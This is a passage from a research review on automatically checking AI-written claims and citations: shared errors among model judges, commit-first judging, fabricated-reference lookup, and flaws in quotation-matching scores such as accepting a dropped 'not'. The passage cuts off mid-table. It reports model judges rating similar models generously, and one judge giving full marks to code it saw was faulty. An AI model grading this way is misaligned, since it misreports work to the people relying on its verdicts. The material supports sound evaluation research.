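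Kohli's finding that the best single judge matches or beats the panel is less general. *SynthAVE* (2026) applied the same formula to 21 judge configurations that checked product data for online shops. The 21 configurations were worth only 2.6 votes, yet the panel beat every individual judge. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best model alone scored 90.5%. Presumably a panel loses to its best member when that member is much more accurate than the others, and identifying that member takes labelled data.

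*Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) raises a different objection to n_eff. Because n_eff is an average over all items, it can undervalue a check that matters only on the few items where one vote decides the result.

### The same wrong answers

Kohli measured whether judges fail on the same items. When a question has more than two possible answers, models can also choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the multiple-choice answers of 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on Hugging Face and 60% on HELM. If they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers, they would have matched 13% and 33% of the time, respectively.

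Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more on wrong answers. So did pairs of accurate models, even after the researchers adjusted for both factors. Accurate models could agree this way without reasoning alike. If an answer key is wrong, they will agree on the right answer and all be marked wrong. They also get the easy questions right, so their remaining errors may be concentrated on questions with one very plausible wrong option.

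Kim and colleagues then used one model as the judge, grading the others against its answers. This gave credit for wrong answers that matched the judge's and denied credit for right answers that didn't. As a result, models weaker than the judge generally scored too high and stronger ones too low. Scores were most inflated for models from the judge's own company or family. Self-preference would produce a similar pattern, but here the inflation came only from shared mistakes.

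Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar effect when judges graded free-text answers. They first needed a measure of similarity that did not simply reward accuracy, since two independent models that are each 90% accurate will both give the right answer 81% of the time. Their measure is

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

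where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies. Agreement counts the answer options chosen, weighted by the probability each model gives them.

Nine judges then marked answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without a reference answer. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself. Adjusted for the models' true accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

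Goel and colleagues also found, across 130 models, that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different developers. They caution that they have not shown that similarity to the judge causes the generous marks. Showing this would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable.

A different type of program may also make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language-model judges with "decision models", a cheaper type of automatic grader. On a set of medical conversations, three language models judged the cases that one decision model had got most confidently wrong. They gave the same wrong answer in 32 of 36 verdicts, while independent errors would have produced about 10. Some of these cases may be mislabeled, since a wrong label makes every competent grader look wrong. Still, an entailment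 model needs to be tested on the claims that model judges get wrong before it can count as a second opinion.

### Correcting a judge with human labels

Human labels might correct for shared errors if adding judges doesn't remove them. A team can have people label a small random sample of claims, measure the judge's average error on that sample, and subtract it from the judge's average score on the remaining claims. This gives an unbiased estimate of the share of supported claims, but it doesn't show which claims the judge got wrong.

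Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, calculated how much human labelling a model judge can save. For yes-or-no scores, the largest share of labels it can save equals the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. They proved that this share is at most one half if the judge agrees with the truth no more often than the graded model succeeds at its task. In that case, a team that would need 1,000 human labels without a judge still needs at least 500 with one, however many verdicts the judge produces. In their experiments, the saving exceeded one half only when strong models graded much weaker ones.

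The theorem applies to the new FACTS Grounding judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, because each agreed with the human raters on fewer responses than the raters marked as grounded. Their error counts in the previous section give squared correlations of about 0.12 and 0.09. GPT-5's verdicts could therefore have reduced the number of human labels needed to estimate how often responses are grounded by at most 12%, and Gemini's by at most 9%.

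Dorner and colleagues note that larger savings are possible when checking is much easier than doing the task, or when there is plenty of data to train a specialised evaluator. Comparing one short claim with one passage may meet the first condition, but judging a long response in a single verdict, as in FACTS, evidently doesn't.

### Judges that answer first

Another proposal, commit-first judging, aims to stop the candidate answer from influencing the judge. The judge first solves the problem and commits to an answer, then accepts the candidate only if it matches. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, cites an earlier experiment by C. Zhou in which a judge that reasoned step by step with the candidate in view accepted 72% of wrong answers. Committing to an answer first cut this to 1.2%. Gozel found no commit-first judge among 24 relevant default configurations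 in eight popular evaluation frameworks.

To test the method, Gozel had Claude Sonnet 5 write small Python programs in 12 rounds of eight. The two best-scoring programs in each round were the starting point for the next. Half of the score came from tests and half from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8. A separate set of hidden tests, which did not affect the selection, showed whether the programs worked.

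One task was to merge overlapping or touching intervals. With the usual judge, 90 of 96 programs in one run and 93 of 96 in another scored well but failed the hidden tests. Many of these programs merged intervals that do not touch, such as 1–2 and 3–4. The judge pointed to the faulty line in the winning program, described what it did, and gave it as a reason for full marks. With a commit-first judge, no program in either run scored well but failed the hidden tests.

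On a second task, parsing durations, the number rose from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. The judge's own solution wrongly accepted malformed input, so matching it meant copying the mistake. On the other two tasks, Sonnet wrote correct programs from the start, so there were no errors for a judge to miss.

Even the success on intervals was partly luck. When Gozel separately asked Opus to solve that task three times, it succeeded once. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded all three times, and when it served as the ordinary judge, only 4 of the 96 programs scored well but failed the hidden tests. A judge's performance therefore depends on the task as well as the model, and a few trial questions can reveal a weakness. The evidence comes from four small tasks and one judge family, and Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators.

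In a source check, committing first would mean asking the judge how old George Harrison was when "Wonderwall Music" came out, and showing it the claim only after it had answered from the passage. A confident but false claim then couldn't sway the judge's reading. But if the judge misread the passage on its own, it would reject a correct claim and accept one that matched its misreading.

Gozel also checked the claims about earlier research in the study's own evaluation criteria. Each claim containing a number needed a ledger entry with a verbatim quotation from the source and the quotation's location, and a program blocked publication until every entry was complete. Five of the 15 claims in the first draft failed. The source contradicted one, and the other four were broader than the evidence. In one case, the draft attributed the same figure to two arms of an experiment.

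Fifteen claims by one author are too few to establish a general error rate, but this author had read the sources and was under no deadline. The final ledger has 26 entries: 25 are verified and one is marked as the author's own arithmetic. A reader still has to notice when a claim goes further than its quotation, but seeing the two side by side makes this much easier.

### When the writer and the judge share an error

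The overlap that matters most in a source check is between the model that wrote the claim and the model that judges it. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for two models that assess the same false claims. If the models accept shares p₁ and p₂ of them, and their errors have correlation ρ, then the share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

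If one model accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%, both accept 0.5% of them when their errors are independent, and 5% when the weaker model makes every error the better one makes. At Kohli's average correlation of 0.391, both accept 3.1%.

Now suppose that the first model is the writer, and that its false claims are the 10% it would accept. The judge accepts 31% of these, but a test on a random sample of false claims would have put its false acceptance rate at 5%. The test underestimates the rate because both models would reject most of the false claims in the sample, whereas the first model has already accepted every false claim in the report. Real writers and judges may share even more errors, since Gorbett and colleagues expect errors to correlate more strongly when one model judges another's text.

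Choosing a judge from another model family gives only limited protection against shared mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with probes, which are small classifiers that classify claims using a model's internal activations. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Much of the overlap comes from the p₁p₂ term, which depends only on accuracy, so a judge from another family can be a worse choice if it is less accurate.

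Giving the judge the source removes one kind of shared error, which comes from what models remember or fail to remember. In *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026), three small models from different families judged factual claims in which a number or a name had been changed. Without a source, all three accepted the same false claim 3 times as often as independent judges would have when a number was wrong, and 18 times as often when a name was wrong. When the same judges saw a trusted reference text, they never all accepted the same false claim, either in this set or in a set of scientific claims.

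Shared reading errors are harder to remove. Kohli's judges were given the relevant text for every inference item and still failed on the same items. If a study reports that patients who took a drug had fewer heart attacks, and the writer claims that the drug prevents heart attacks, a judge that makes the same inference will find the claim supported, and a second judge may well agree.

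## Does the cited source exist, and does it contain the quoted words?

A program that looks up a title in a catalogue or searches a document for a string of characters doesn't interpret the text, so it can't repeat a model's misreading of it. But it can only check whether a cited work exists or whether the work contains certain words.

### Looking up a reference

*Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2027) reproduces two references from a 2025 paper in computing education. The first is to "Novice Programming Mistakes: A Large-Scale Replication Study", and no work with that title appears to exist. The second is to a real paper, "Conversing with Copilot", but gives the wrong year and credits three people who did not write it.

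A lookup program splits such a reference into fields such as authors, title, venue and year, then searches for the title in a bibliographic database like Crossref, OpenAlex or Semantic Scholar. The program accepts the reference if one of the closest records is similar enough. The comparison has to tolerate small differences because authors make typing errors and text extracted from a PDF often contains broken words.

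Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, use a standard measure of similarity. The edit distance d between two titles is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Then

similarity = 1 − d / (length of the longer title).

They require a similarity of at least 0.9, so a 60-character title can differ from the database record by up to six characters.

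Researchers extracted 741,656 references from 17,842 papers at computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025. Their program checked the references that mentioned those conferences or the preprint server arXiv, and flagged 4,104 of them in 2,950 papers. They then searched for the flagged works by hand and found a fabricated reference in only 295 of those papers.

Papers with more flagged references were much more likely to contain a fabricated one. The share was 5% for papers with one flag, 14% with two, 41% with three and 61% with four, and all ten papers with nine or more flags contained at least one fabrication. Sakai and colleagues explain that parsing errors rarely affect several references in the same paper. One unmatched reference is therefore weak evidence of fabrication, while four justify a closer look.

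A program that compares only titles would accept the "Conversing with Copilot" reference. Comparing authors as well would catch it, but would also raise many false alarms. Denny and colleagues matched references to records in the digital library of the ACM, a computing society, and examined 828 whose author lists seemed not to match. Only 225 had a real error in the author list, usually a missing name. In 229 cases the printed reference was correct and the library's data were wrong, and 188 were acceptable variants. Even the real errors were not all fabrications, since people also leave out authors.

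### Counting fabricated references in 2.5 million papers

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked up the titles of 111 million references in papers from arXiv, the biology preprint server bioRxiv, the social science repository SSRN and the biomedical archive PubMed Central. An index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex had a match for 95.1% of the references.

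The other 4.9% amount to more than five million references, and most of them were not fabricated. Many pointed to websites and other non-academic sources, and in others the program had extracted the title badly. The researchers then used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove entries that were unlikely to be academic references, which cut the unmatched share to 2.33%. They used it again to re-extract the remaining titles, which cut the share to 1.54%. Finally, they searched Google Scholar and counted a reference as matched if the search returned either the work itself or several papers citing the same title.

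Some genuine references still had no match after all this, as was the case before chatbots existed. Zhao and colleagues therefore don't label any single reference as fabricated. The unmatched rate was fairly stable until late 2022, so they treat that earlier rate as the procedure's ordinary error and count only the excess. By August 2025, the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. They estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 fabricated references in 2025.

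Subtracting the earlier rate also removes most of the error that GPT-4o-mini could introduce. If the model misreads the same share of titles from 2021 as from 2025, those errors cancel out. Errors that became more common over time would still inflate the excess, for example if authors began to cite more works that the databases don't cover. Such errors probably don't explain most of the rise, because the excess was larger in the arXiv subfields where abstracts showed more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44).

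The Google Scholar step probably pushes the estimate in the other direction, because it accepts any title that several papers cite, even if the work doesn't exist. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that correspond to no real publication and exist only because other papers cite them. As these entries accumulate, a lookup will accept more fabricated references. Journals remove few of these references. When bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references later appeared in PubMed Central, 85.3% of the fabricated references were still there.

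### Five tools on the same 104 references

An editor needs a verdict on each reference, not just an estimate for a whole collection. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five tools that give such verdicts. They checked 104 references from three documents by hand and found 71 genuine and 33 problematic. The problematic category includes references with wrong authors, titles or identifiers, as well as works that don't exist.

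| Tool | Problematic references it flagged (of 33) | Genuine references it flagged (of 71) | Share of its flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47% |

RefChecker missed only one problematic reference, but it also flagged half of the genuine ones. HalRef's flags were no more informative than random flags, since 32% of all references were problematic. Badalova and Mayr attribute the errors to faulty PDF extraction, gaps in the databases and incomplete records. The sample is small, and 26 of the 33 problematic references come from one document, so the ranking of the tools could easily change on other papers.

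The false alarms would be more of a problem in ordinary use, where fabricated references are much rarer. If one reference in 100 were problematic and RefChecker erred at the same rates, it would flag about 51 references in a batch of 100, and all but one of those would be genuine references. An acceptance from such a tool is more useful than a flag, which is a reason to search for the work by hand.

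*Hallucination Detector* (2026) tests a reference checker on 100 known fabrications from papers accepted at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. This measures how many fabrications the checker catches but not how often it wrongly flags genuine references, so a tool that flagged every reference would get a perfect score.

Results also depend on how a study counts references that a tool could not verify. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for reference checkers, counts "could not verify" as an acceptance when it calculates the share of bad references detected. This makes a cautious tool look less sensitive than it would if an editor followed up every unverified reference.

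Some of these checkers also rely on language models. RefChecker uses one to search the web and recheck suspicious references. *CiteCheck* (2026) retrieves the closest record, has a model score the match from 0 to 10, and uses fixed thresholds to turn the score into a label. Comparing two short sets of bibliographic details is easier than judging whether a source supports a claim, but the verdict still comes from a model.

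Identifiers can reduce the dependence on titles. Many references include a digital object identifier (DOI), a code that leads to one registered publication. Badalova and Mayr describe an audit in *The Lancet* that compared about 97 million biomedical references with the details registered under their DOIs or PubMed numbers. The auditors called a reference fabricated only if the details conflicted and the title was also missing from the major databases. The title check matters because a mistyped DOI can lead to the wrong paper when the cited work is real.

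### Exact matches, normalised matches and ellipses

Once the source has been found, a program can check any words that the AI system claims to quote from it. The simplest test is exact match, in which the program searches the source for the quotation as an unbroken run of characters. A long quotation will almost never pass by accident, so a pass shows that the source contains those words, but the quotation may still be misleading. Suppose that a medical guideline contains this sentence: "Children with a viral infection should not be given aspirin for pain." The quotation "be given aspirin for pain" would pass, although it leaves out the "not" just before it. The same quotation with a capital "B" would fail, because exact match treats capital and lowercase letters as different characters.

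Exact match also rejects good quotations over trivial differences, such as a capital letter, a curly quotation mark or a line break. Many checkers therefore normalise both texts first. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) test quotations from medical guidelines and accept a quotation that matches at any of three tiers. The first tier is exact match. The second compares the texts after a program converts both to lower case, makes quotation marks, dashes and spaces uniform, and removes reference markers and bullets.

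Matching after normalisation, the second tier, made a large difference for weak models but almost none for strong ones. Only 45% of the quotations from Claude Haiku 4.5 matched exactly, and another 24% matched after normalisation. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 99.5% and 0.5%. Normalisation can also erase meaningful differences. For example, one standard way of simplifying special characters turns 10² into 102.

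The third tier allows ellipses. The program splits the quotation at each ellipsis and ignores fragments shorter than ten characters. At least two fragments must remain, and they must occur in the source in the same order. "Children with a viral infection should … be given aspirin for pain" would meet these conditions even if the ellipsis replaced the word "not". The simplest remedy is to have a person read every quotation with an ellipsis. This would take little time, because the third tier accounted for 7% of GPT-4.1-mini's quotations and at most about 2% of any other model's.

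### Similarity scores and the missing "not"

A quotation with a typing error or a slightly changed word fails all three tiers. Fuzzy matching accepts it if it is close enough to some part of the source. *A Unifying Scheme for Extractive Content Selection Tasks* (2025) uses edit distance, counted in words or word fragments instead of characters. The distance may be at most 15% of the quotation's length and never more than ten. If each word counts as one unit, a seven-word quotation can pass with a one-word difference from the source, even if that word is "not".

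Another common measure is the similarity ratio, 2M/T. M is the number of characters that match in order, and T is the total number of characters in the two texts. Identical texts score 1, and texts with nothing in common score 0. Compare "should not be given aspirin", which has 27 characters including spaces, with "should be given aspirin", which has 23. All 23 characters of the shorter text match, so the ratio is

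2 × 23 / (27 + 23) = 0.92.

Counting words instead gives 2 × 4 / 9 = 0.89, and similarity based on edit distance gives 1 − 4/27 = 0.85. A threshold of 0.8 would accept the altered quotation by any of these measures, even though it reverses the advice.

Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because a missing word lowers the score less in a longer quotation. If the original sentence has 100 characters and the quotation omits only "not" and a space, the ratio is 2 × 96 / 196 = 0.98. A faithful quotation with a few scanning errors could easily score lower. A better procedure uses the score only to find the closest passage in the source, then checks which words differ. A program can display those words next to the quotation and reject any quotation that adds or drops a word such as "not", "no" or "except".

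*'The Order in the Horse's Heart'* (2026), a study of biblical allusions in Cormac McCarthy's novels, used an even looser check on quotations from the King James Bible, searching its text for four-word fragments of each one. If one matching fragment is enough, an invented verse that contains "it came to pass" will be accepted. This may be acceptable for discarding obvious inventions before scholars read the rest, but it does not show that a quotation is accurate.

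### Comparing a short quotation with a long passage

The similarity ratio can also fail in the opposite direction. Suppose that a quotation of 100 characters is word for word correct, and that a program compares it with the whole 900-character passage from which it comes. Every character of the quotation matches, but the ratio is only

2 × 100 / (100 + 900) = 0.2.

The score is low because the passage is longer than the quotation, not because the quotation is inaccurate. To avoid this, the program should compare the quotation with each stretch of the passage of about the same length, calculate the ratio each time, and keep the highest score. The correct quotation then scores 1.

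*Models for minimalist RAG* (Subramanian, Gungor and Elango, 2026) contains this error. The paper describes a small model trained to answer questions from supplied passages, and reports that 494 of the model's direct quotations, or 38.8%, were accurate. The method in the appendix compares each quotation with the whole passage, and calls it exact if the similarity ratio is at least 0.8 and inaccurate if the ratio is below 0.5. With this ratio, even a perfect quotation reaches 0.5 only if it is at least a third as long as the passage, and 0.8 only if it is at least two thirds as long. The model's quotations may therefore have been much more accurate than the 38.8% suggests.

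Other projects avoid the problem. *Literary Evidence Retrieval via Long-Context Language Models* (2025) uses a "partial ratio", which compares the shorter text with the best-matching stretch of the longer one, to check whether a model's quotation comes from a given novel. Amiri and Bocklitz (2026) also use a partial ratio, along with edit distance, in *ChemQuests*. They had GPT-4o write 1,550 questions and answers about chemistry papers, each with a supporting snippet. Their program first looks for an exact match for the snippet. If it finds none, it moves a 400-character window along the paper in steps of 100 characters and accepts a similarity of at least 80%.

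This check passed 952 of the 1,550 pairs. Amiri and Bocklitz reviewed a tenth of the passing pairs by hand and estimated that more than 95% were accurate. They report no review of the 598 rejected pairs, so the rate of false rejections is unknown. The aspirin quotation would also pass an 80% threshold.

A more complicated score can hide a different mistake. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenNovelty*, check quotations in reports on whether a research paper is new. Their program divides each quotation into pieces and counts a piece as found if at least 60% of its words match the source. The confidence score is

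0.7 × (average match among the pieces found) + 0.3 × (share of pieces found),

and the program halves it if the matches are far apart. A quotation passes if it scores above 0.6. Now take a quotation in ten pieces, one copied exactly and nine invented. The average covers only the piece that the program found, so the score is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.73, and the quotation passes. Averaging over all ten pieces would bring the score down to 0.1 if the invented pieces matched nothing. Anyone who relies on a quotation checker should test it with a few deliberately damaged quotations, which takes minutes and would expose each of these faults.

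### Accurate quotations that don't cover the claim

In the study of medical guidelines, Zhang and colleagues also measured how often accurate quotations fully support the claims they accompany. They asked 14 models 222 clinical questions, which another model had written from four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. Each model received relevant sections of the guidelines and had to answer in two or three sentences, with a short verbatim quotation after each claim.

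A program checked the quotations in the three tiers described above. A model judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, then decided whether the quotations that had passed supported every point of the claim. The judge saw only the question, the claim and its quotations. The table shows results for seven of the models, as shares of all their claims. The last column adds claims for which a wider search of the guidelines found the missing evidence.

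| Model | Has a verbatim quotation | Quotation fully supports the claim | After a wider search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

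All of Claude Opus 5's quotations passed the check. The missing 2% in the first column are claims without a quotation. But the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of its claims and partially supported most of the others. For example, Opus 5 wrote that a patient should hear about taking low-dose aspirin from the 12th week of pregnancy to reduce her risk of preeclampsia. The quotation covered the aspirin, the dose and the purpose, but not the 12th week.

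Claim length explains part of the gap between models, since a claim with more details needs more evidence. More than half of Opus 5's claims had at least 35 words, and the quotations fully supported only 28% of those. But even among claims under 25 words, the quotations fully supported 59% of Opus 5's claims and 81% of GPT-5.4's.

The support figures depend on a model judge, so Zhang and colleagues validated it. Two of the study's authors labelled 70 claims without seeing the judge's verdicts. Their agreement with the judge, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.86 and 0.81, about the same as their agreement with each other (0.85). Both accepted all 30 claims that the judge rated fully supported. Of the 30 it rated partly supported, one annotator considered four fully supported and the other five. The judge therefore seems somewhat too strict. If it was equally strict with Opus 5, the true support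 figure would be about 46% instead of 37%, still less than half of the 98% that the quotation check alone would suggest.

Other sources of variation are similar in size. When the researchers ran Opus 5 twice more, full support rose to 43% both times. With Grok 4.3 as the judge, the share of quoted claims with full support fell from 38% to 30%. The gap between accurate quotation and full support remained in each case.

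Most of the missing evidence was in the guidelines. For each partly supported claim with an unsupported detail, Zhang and colleagues asked DeepSeek V4 Flash to find the missing evidence in the sections the answering model had read. A program then confirmed that the returned passages were verbatim. This raised the figure for Opus 5 from 37.1% to 85.1%. The higher figure is less certain because the same model found each passage and decided it was sufficient. The 70 hand-labelled claims tested only that model's original verdicts. But the result suggests that Opus 5 mostly quoted too little and invented much less than one might infer from the 37.1%.

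A better prompt made up some of the difference. The original prompt asked for a "short" quotation. When the researchers asked instead for a passage that supported every point of the claim, Opus 5's figure rose to 54.0%, and GPT-5.4's rose from 75.6% to 88.2%.

### Having a program copy the words

The checks so far look for errors after a model has written a quotation. Small models often make such errors, and training reduces them but does not eliminate them. In *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion*, Chen and Ou (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters to extract parents' concerns from interviews. Training raised the share of quotations that the model copied verbatim from 25% to 81%.

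In another design, the model chooses which part of the source to quote, and an ordinary program copies the text. The software developer Simon Willison describes one version, which Matt Yeung called Deterministic Quoting. Its quotations never pass through the model, so the model cannot change their wording.

Anthropic offers a similar feature for its Claude models, described in its November 2026 documentation, *Citations*. The software first divides each source into sentences. The model writes its answer with citations in an internal format, and the software converts each citation into the quoted text and its position in the source. If the source is "The grass is green. The sky is blue." and the question is what colour the grass is, the answer comes with the first sentence and the positions of its first and last characters. For a PDF, the position is a page number. A developer can also divide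 the source into custom blocks, such as the turns of a transcript.

Quoting only whole sentences prevents some of the errors described above. For example, the model cannot cut "should not be given aspirin" in the middle. It can still leave out the next sentence, which might contain an exception. If the software extracts the wrong text from a PDF, the quotation will reproduce the error. The feature also cannot cite scanned pages without extractable text.

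In May 2026, the documentation stated that citations were "guaranteed to contain valid pointers" to the documents. The November version omits that sentence but describes the same conversion. It also warns developers who extract data that the software does not guarantee a citation for every value. A valid pointer guarantees only that the passage exists. The model still chooses the passage and writes the claim beside it, so the kind of gap Zhang and colleagues found between quotation and claim can occur here too.

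Symbolic references, which Hennigen, Shen and colleagues proposed in 2023, extend the idea from quotations to the claim itself. The model receives structured data, such as a table, and writes a placeholder wherever its sentence needs a value. A program then fills in the value from the data. If a record about George Harrison has a field for his date of birth, the model can write "Harrison was born on", followed by a placeholder for that field, and the date in the finished sentence will always match the record. The program doesn't check the words around the placeholder. If the model writes "Harrison released his first solo album on" before the same placeholder, the program will still insert his date of birth, and the sentence will be false.

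## How is a claim matched to the passage it rests on?

Most claims in an AI-written report cite a source without quoting it, and the source may be many pages long. A program has to isolate the claim and find the relevant passage before it can compare them, and a mistake in either step can make a supported claim look invented.

### Splitting a text into claims

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) judges a set of extracted claims by entailment, coverage and decontextualisation. Entailment means that if the original text is true, the extracted claims are also true. Coverage means the claims include everything checkable in the text and leave out the rest. A good method extracts the two numbers from "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes" and drops "iconic".

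Decontextualisation means including in each claim the context it needs. In one of Metropolitansky and Larson's examples, John Smith supports government regulations in a podcast episode about electric vehicles. If the extracted claim is only "John Smith supports government regulations", it could fail because a search turns up his opposition to regulating AI. Missing context can also make a claim pass wrongly. A text about a man who designs buildings might seem to support "Miller has been described as an architect", although the original sentence called Miller the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies. Metropolitansky and Larson count missing context as a fault only if restoring it would change the outcome of the check.

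They do not require claims to be as small as possible, because splitting has no natural end. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" contains two claims, but someone could keep splitting it until they reached "California exists".

Their own method, Claimify, splits an answer into sentences with a standard software toolkit. A language model then removes uncheckable content, resolves ambiguous references and writes out the claims. They compared Claimify with three other methods on answers from Microsoft's Copilot, using GPT-4o for all four. The coverage score in the table also penalises a method for extracting uncheckable content.

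| Method | Claims that follow from the text | Checkable details covered | Coverage score | Claims with adequate context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 83.7 | 80.5% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 62.5 | 79.3% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 57.3 | 78.7% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 56.2 | 78.6% |

The first two columns matter most for a source check. If a claim does not follow from the text, the checker tests something that isn't in the report, which would happen with about one in nine of DnD's claims. If no claim covers a detail, that detail never gets checked, and any error in it goes undetected. Claimify misses about 12% of the checkable details and VeriScore 44%. GPT-4o also did most of the grading, but when the researchers reviewed a sample of 80 sentences by hand, they agreed with 97% of its coverage labels.

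All four methods depend on a language model, as does the extraction step in *LLMpedia*. *HalluTree* (Oomen, Orshansky and colleagues, 2025) uses two small classifiers to check the simpler claims in a summary, but GPT-4o splits the summary, replaces the pronouns and decides which claims are simple. If GPT-4o dropped "in mice" from a claim about a drug, the classifiers would check the wrong claim.

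### Splitting without a language model

The simplest alternative is to treat each sentence as one claim. Splitting sentences into smaller claims made little difference to accuracy in the *MiniCheck* tests. But a single verdict on a whole sentence doesn't show the reader which part failed, and any pronouns in the sentence stay unresolved.

A program can also split sentences by their grammar. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) uses a parser, which labels the grammatical role of each word, and flags a claim as compound if it contains two clauses joined by a conjunction, each with its own subject and verb, an adverbial clause, or a relative clause with its own subject. The rule does not flag "Paris and Berlin". On a sample of 200 claims, it had a false-positive rate of 4%, compared with 19% for a program that looked for words like "and" and "because". The parser is itself a small trained model,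 but it only parses sentences.

In *CREDENCE*, a language model first splits the text into claims, and the rules only check and repair the split. The rules would do worse on their own. One of the paper's examples says that Albert Einstein published special relativity in 1905 and received a Nobel Prize in 1921. "Received" has no subject of its own, so the rule as stated would count this as one claim instead of two. It would also split the sentence about George Harrison where it shouldn't. "When his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released" is an adverbial clause, and cutting there leaves one claim that Harrison was 25 years old and another that his album came out, which loses his age at the release.

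Pronouns are even harder. When the Einstein sentence is split into two claims, the second begins with "He". The program detects the missing name and inserts it, which works because the sentence mentions only one person. In "Einstein wrote to Roosevelt, and he replied in October", a rule that inserts a missing name would have two candidates. A cruder remedy is to leave the claim unchanged and add the preceding sentence to the search query. This usually supplies the name, but also adds some unrelated words.

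### Which sentences does a citation cover?

A citation mark doesn't show how much text the reference is meant to support. *EvidenT* (Kabra, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a system built at Bloomberg, takes the text before each citation as the claim. Onweller and colleagues, as described earlier, also assign a citation to the uncited sentences before it.

These rules can give very different results. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) quotes a model's answer to a question about how long Gabby, a character in the novel *The Choice*, was in a coma. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means that a model writes its answer from documents that a search has found.) The answer has citations after the words "novel" and "the choice", but none after "Gabby is in a coma for three months", the only part that answers the question. If the claim is the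 text before a citation, the checker tests two fragments with almost no content and skips the three months. If the claim is the whole sentence, it tests the three months against documents that the model may have cited only for the novel's title.

A narrow window of text around a citation generally leaves claims unchecked, and a wide one checks the source against sentences it was never meant to support. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, avoid the problem by instructing the model to end every sentence with exactly one citation and discarding any answer in which a sentence breaks this rule. That works in an experiment, but someone checking a finished report has to accept the citations as they are. They can at least count the claims that no citation covers.

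### Cutting the source into passages

Programs usually cut a source into short passages before searching it. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) cut 5.4 million Wikipedia pages into 20.8 million two-sentence passages. Khan and Bhuyan use passages of about 100 tokens.

Splitting a document in the wrong place can separate facts that support a claim only when read together. If the split falls between Harrison's birth date and the release date of his album, neither passage shows how old he was when the album came out. Overlapping passages reduce this risk. In one evaluation, Kabra and colleagues use windows of 256 tokens that start 50 tokens apart, so most of the text appears in about five windows. This requires about five times as many comparisons as splitting without overlap.

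Comparing a claim with the whole document also has a drawback: it can lower the score, because the relevant sentence is a small part of the document. In *LMLineage* (2026), a system for tracing text back to its sources, 84.5% of sentences scored higher against a short window than against the whole document. But a higher score does not prove that the window is the right one, because, as the paper notes, a sentence compared with enough others will score high against some of them by coincidence.

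The worst way to match a claim to its source is to check only the beginning of the source. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that this makes the rate of unsupported citations appear several times higher than it is.

### Ranking passages by shared words

The invented claim "The Marfield bridge closed to traffic in 1987 after a flood" has six search terms once words like "the" and "after" are removed. This table shows three passages from a hypothetical collection of 10,000.

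| Passage | Terms it shares with the claim | Number shared | BM25 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. "Flooding forced Marfield to shut its bridge in 1987." | Marfield, bridge, 1987 | 3 | 15.4 |
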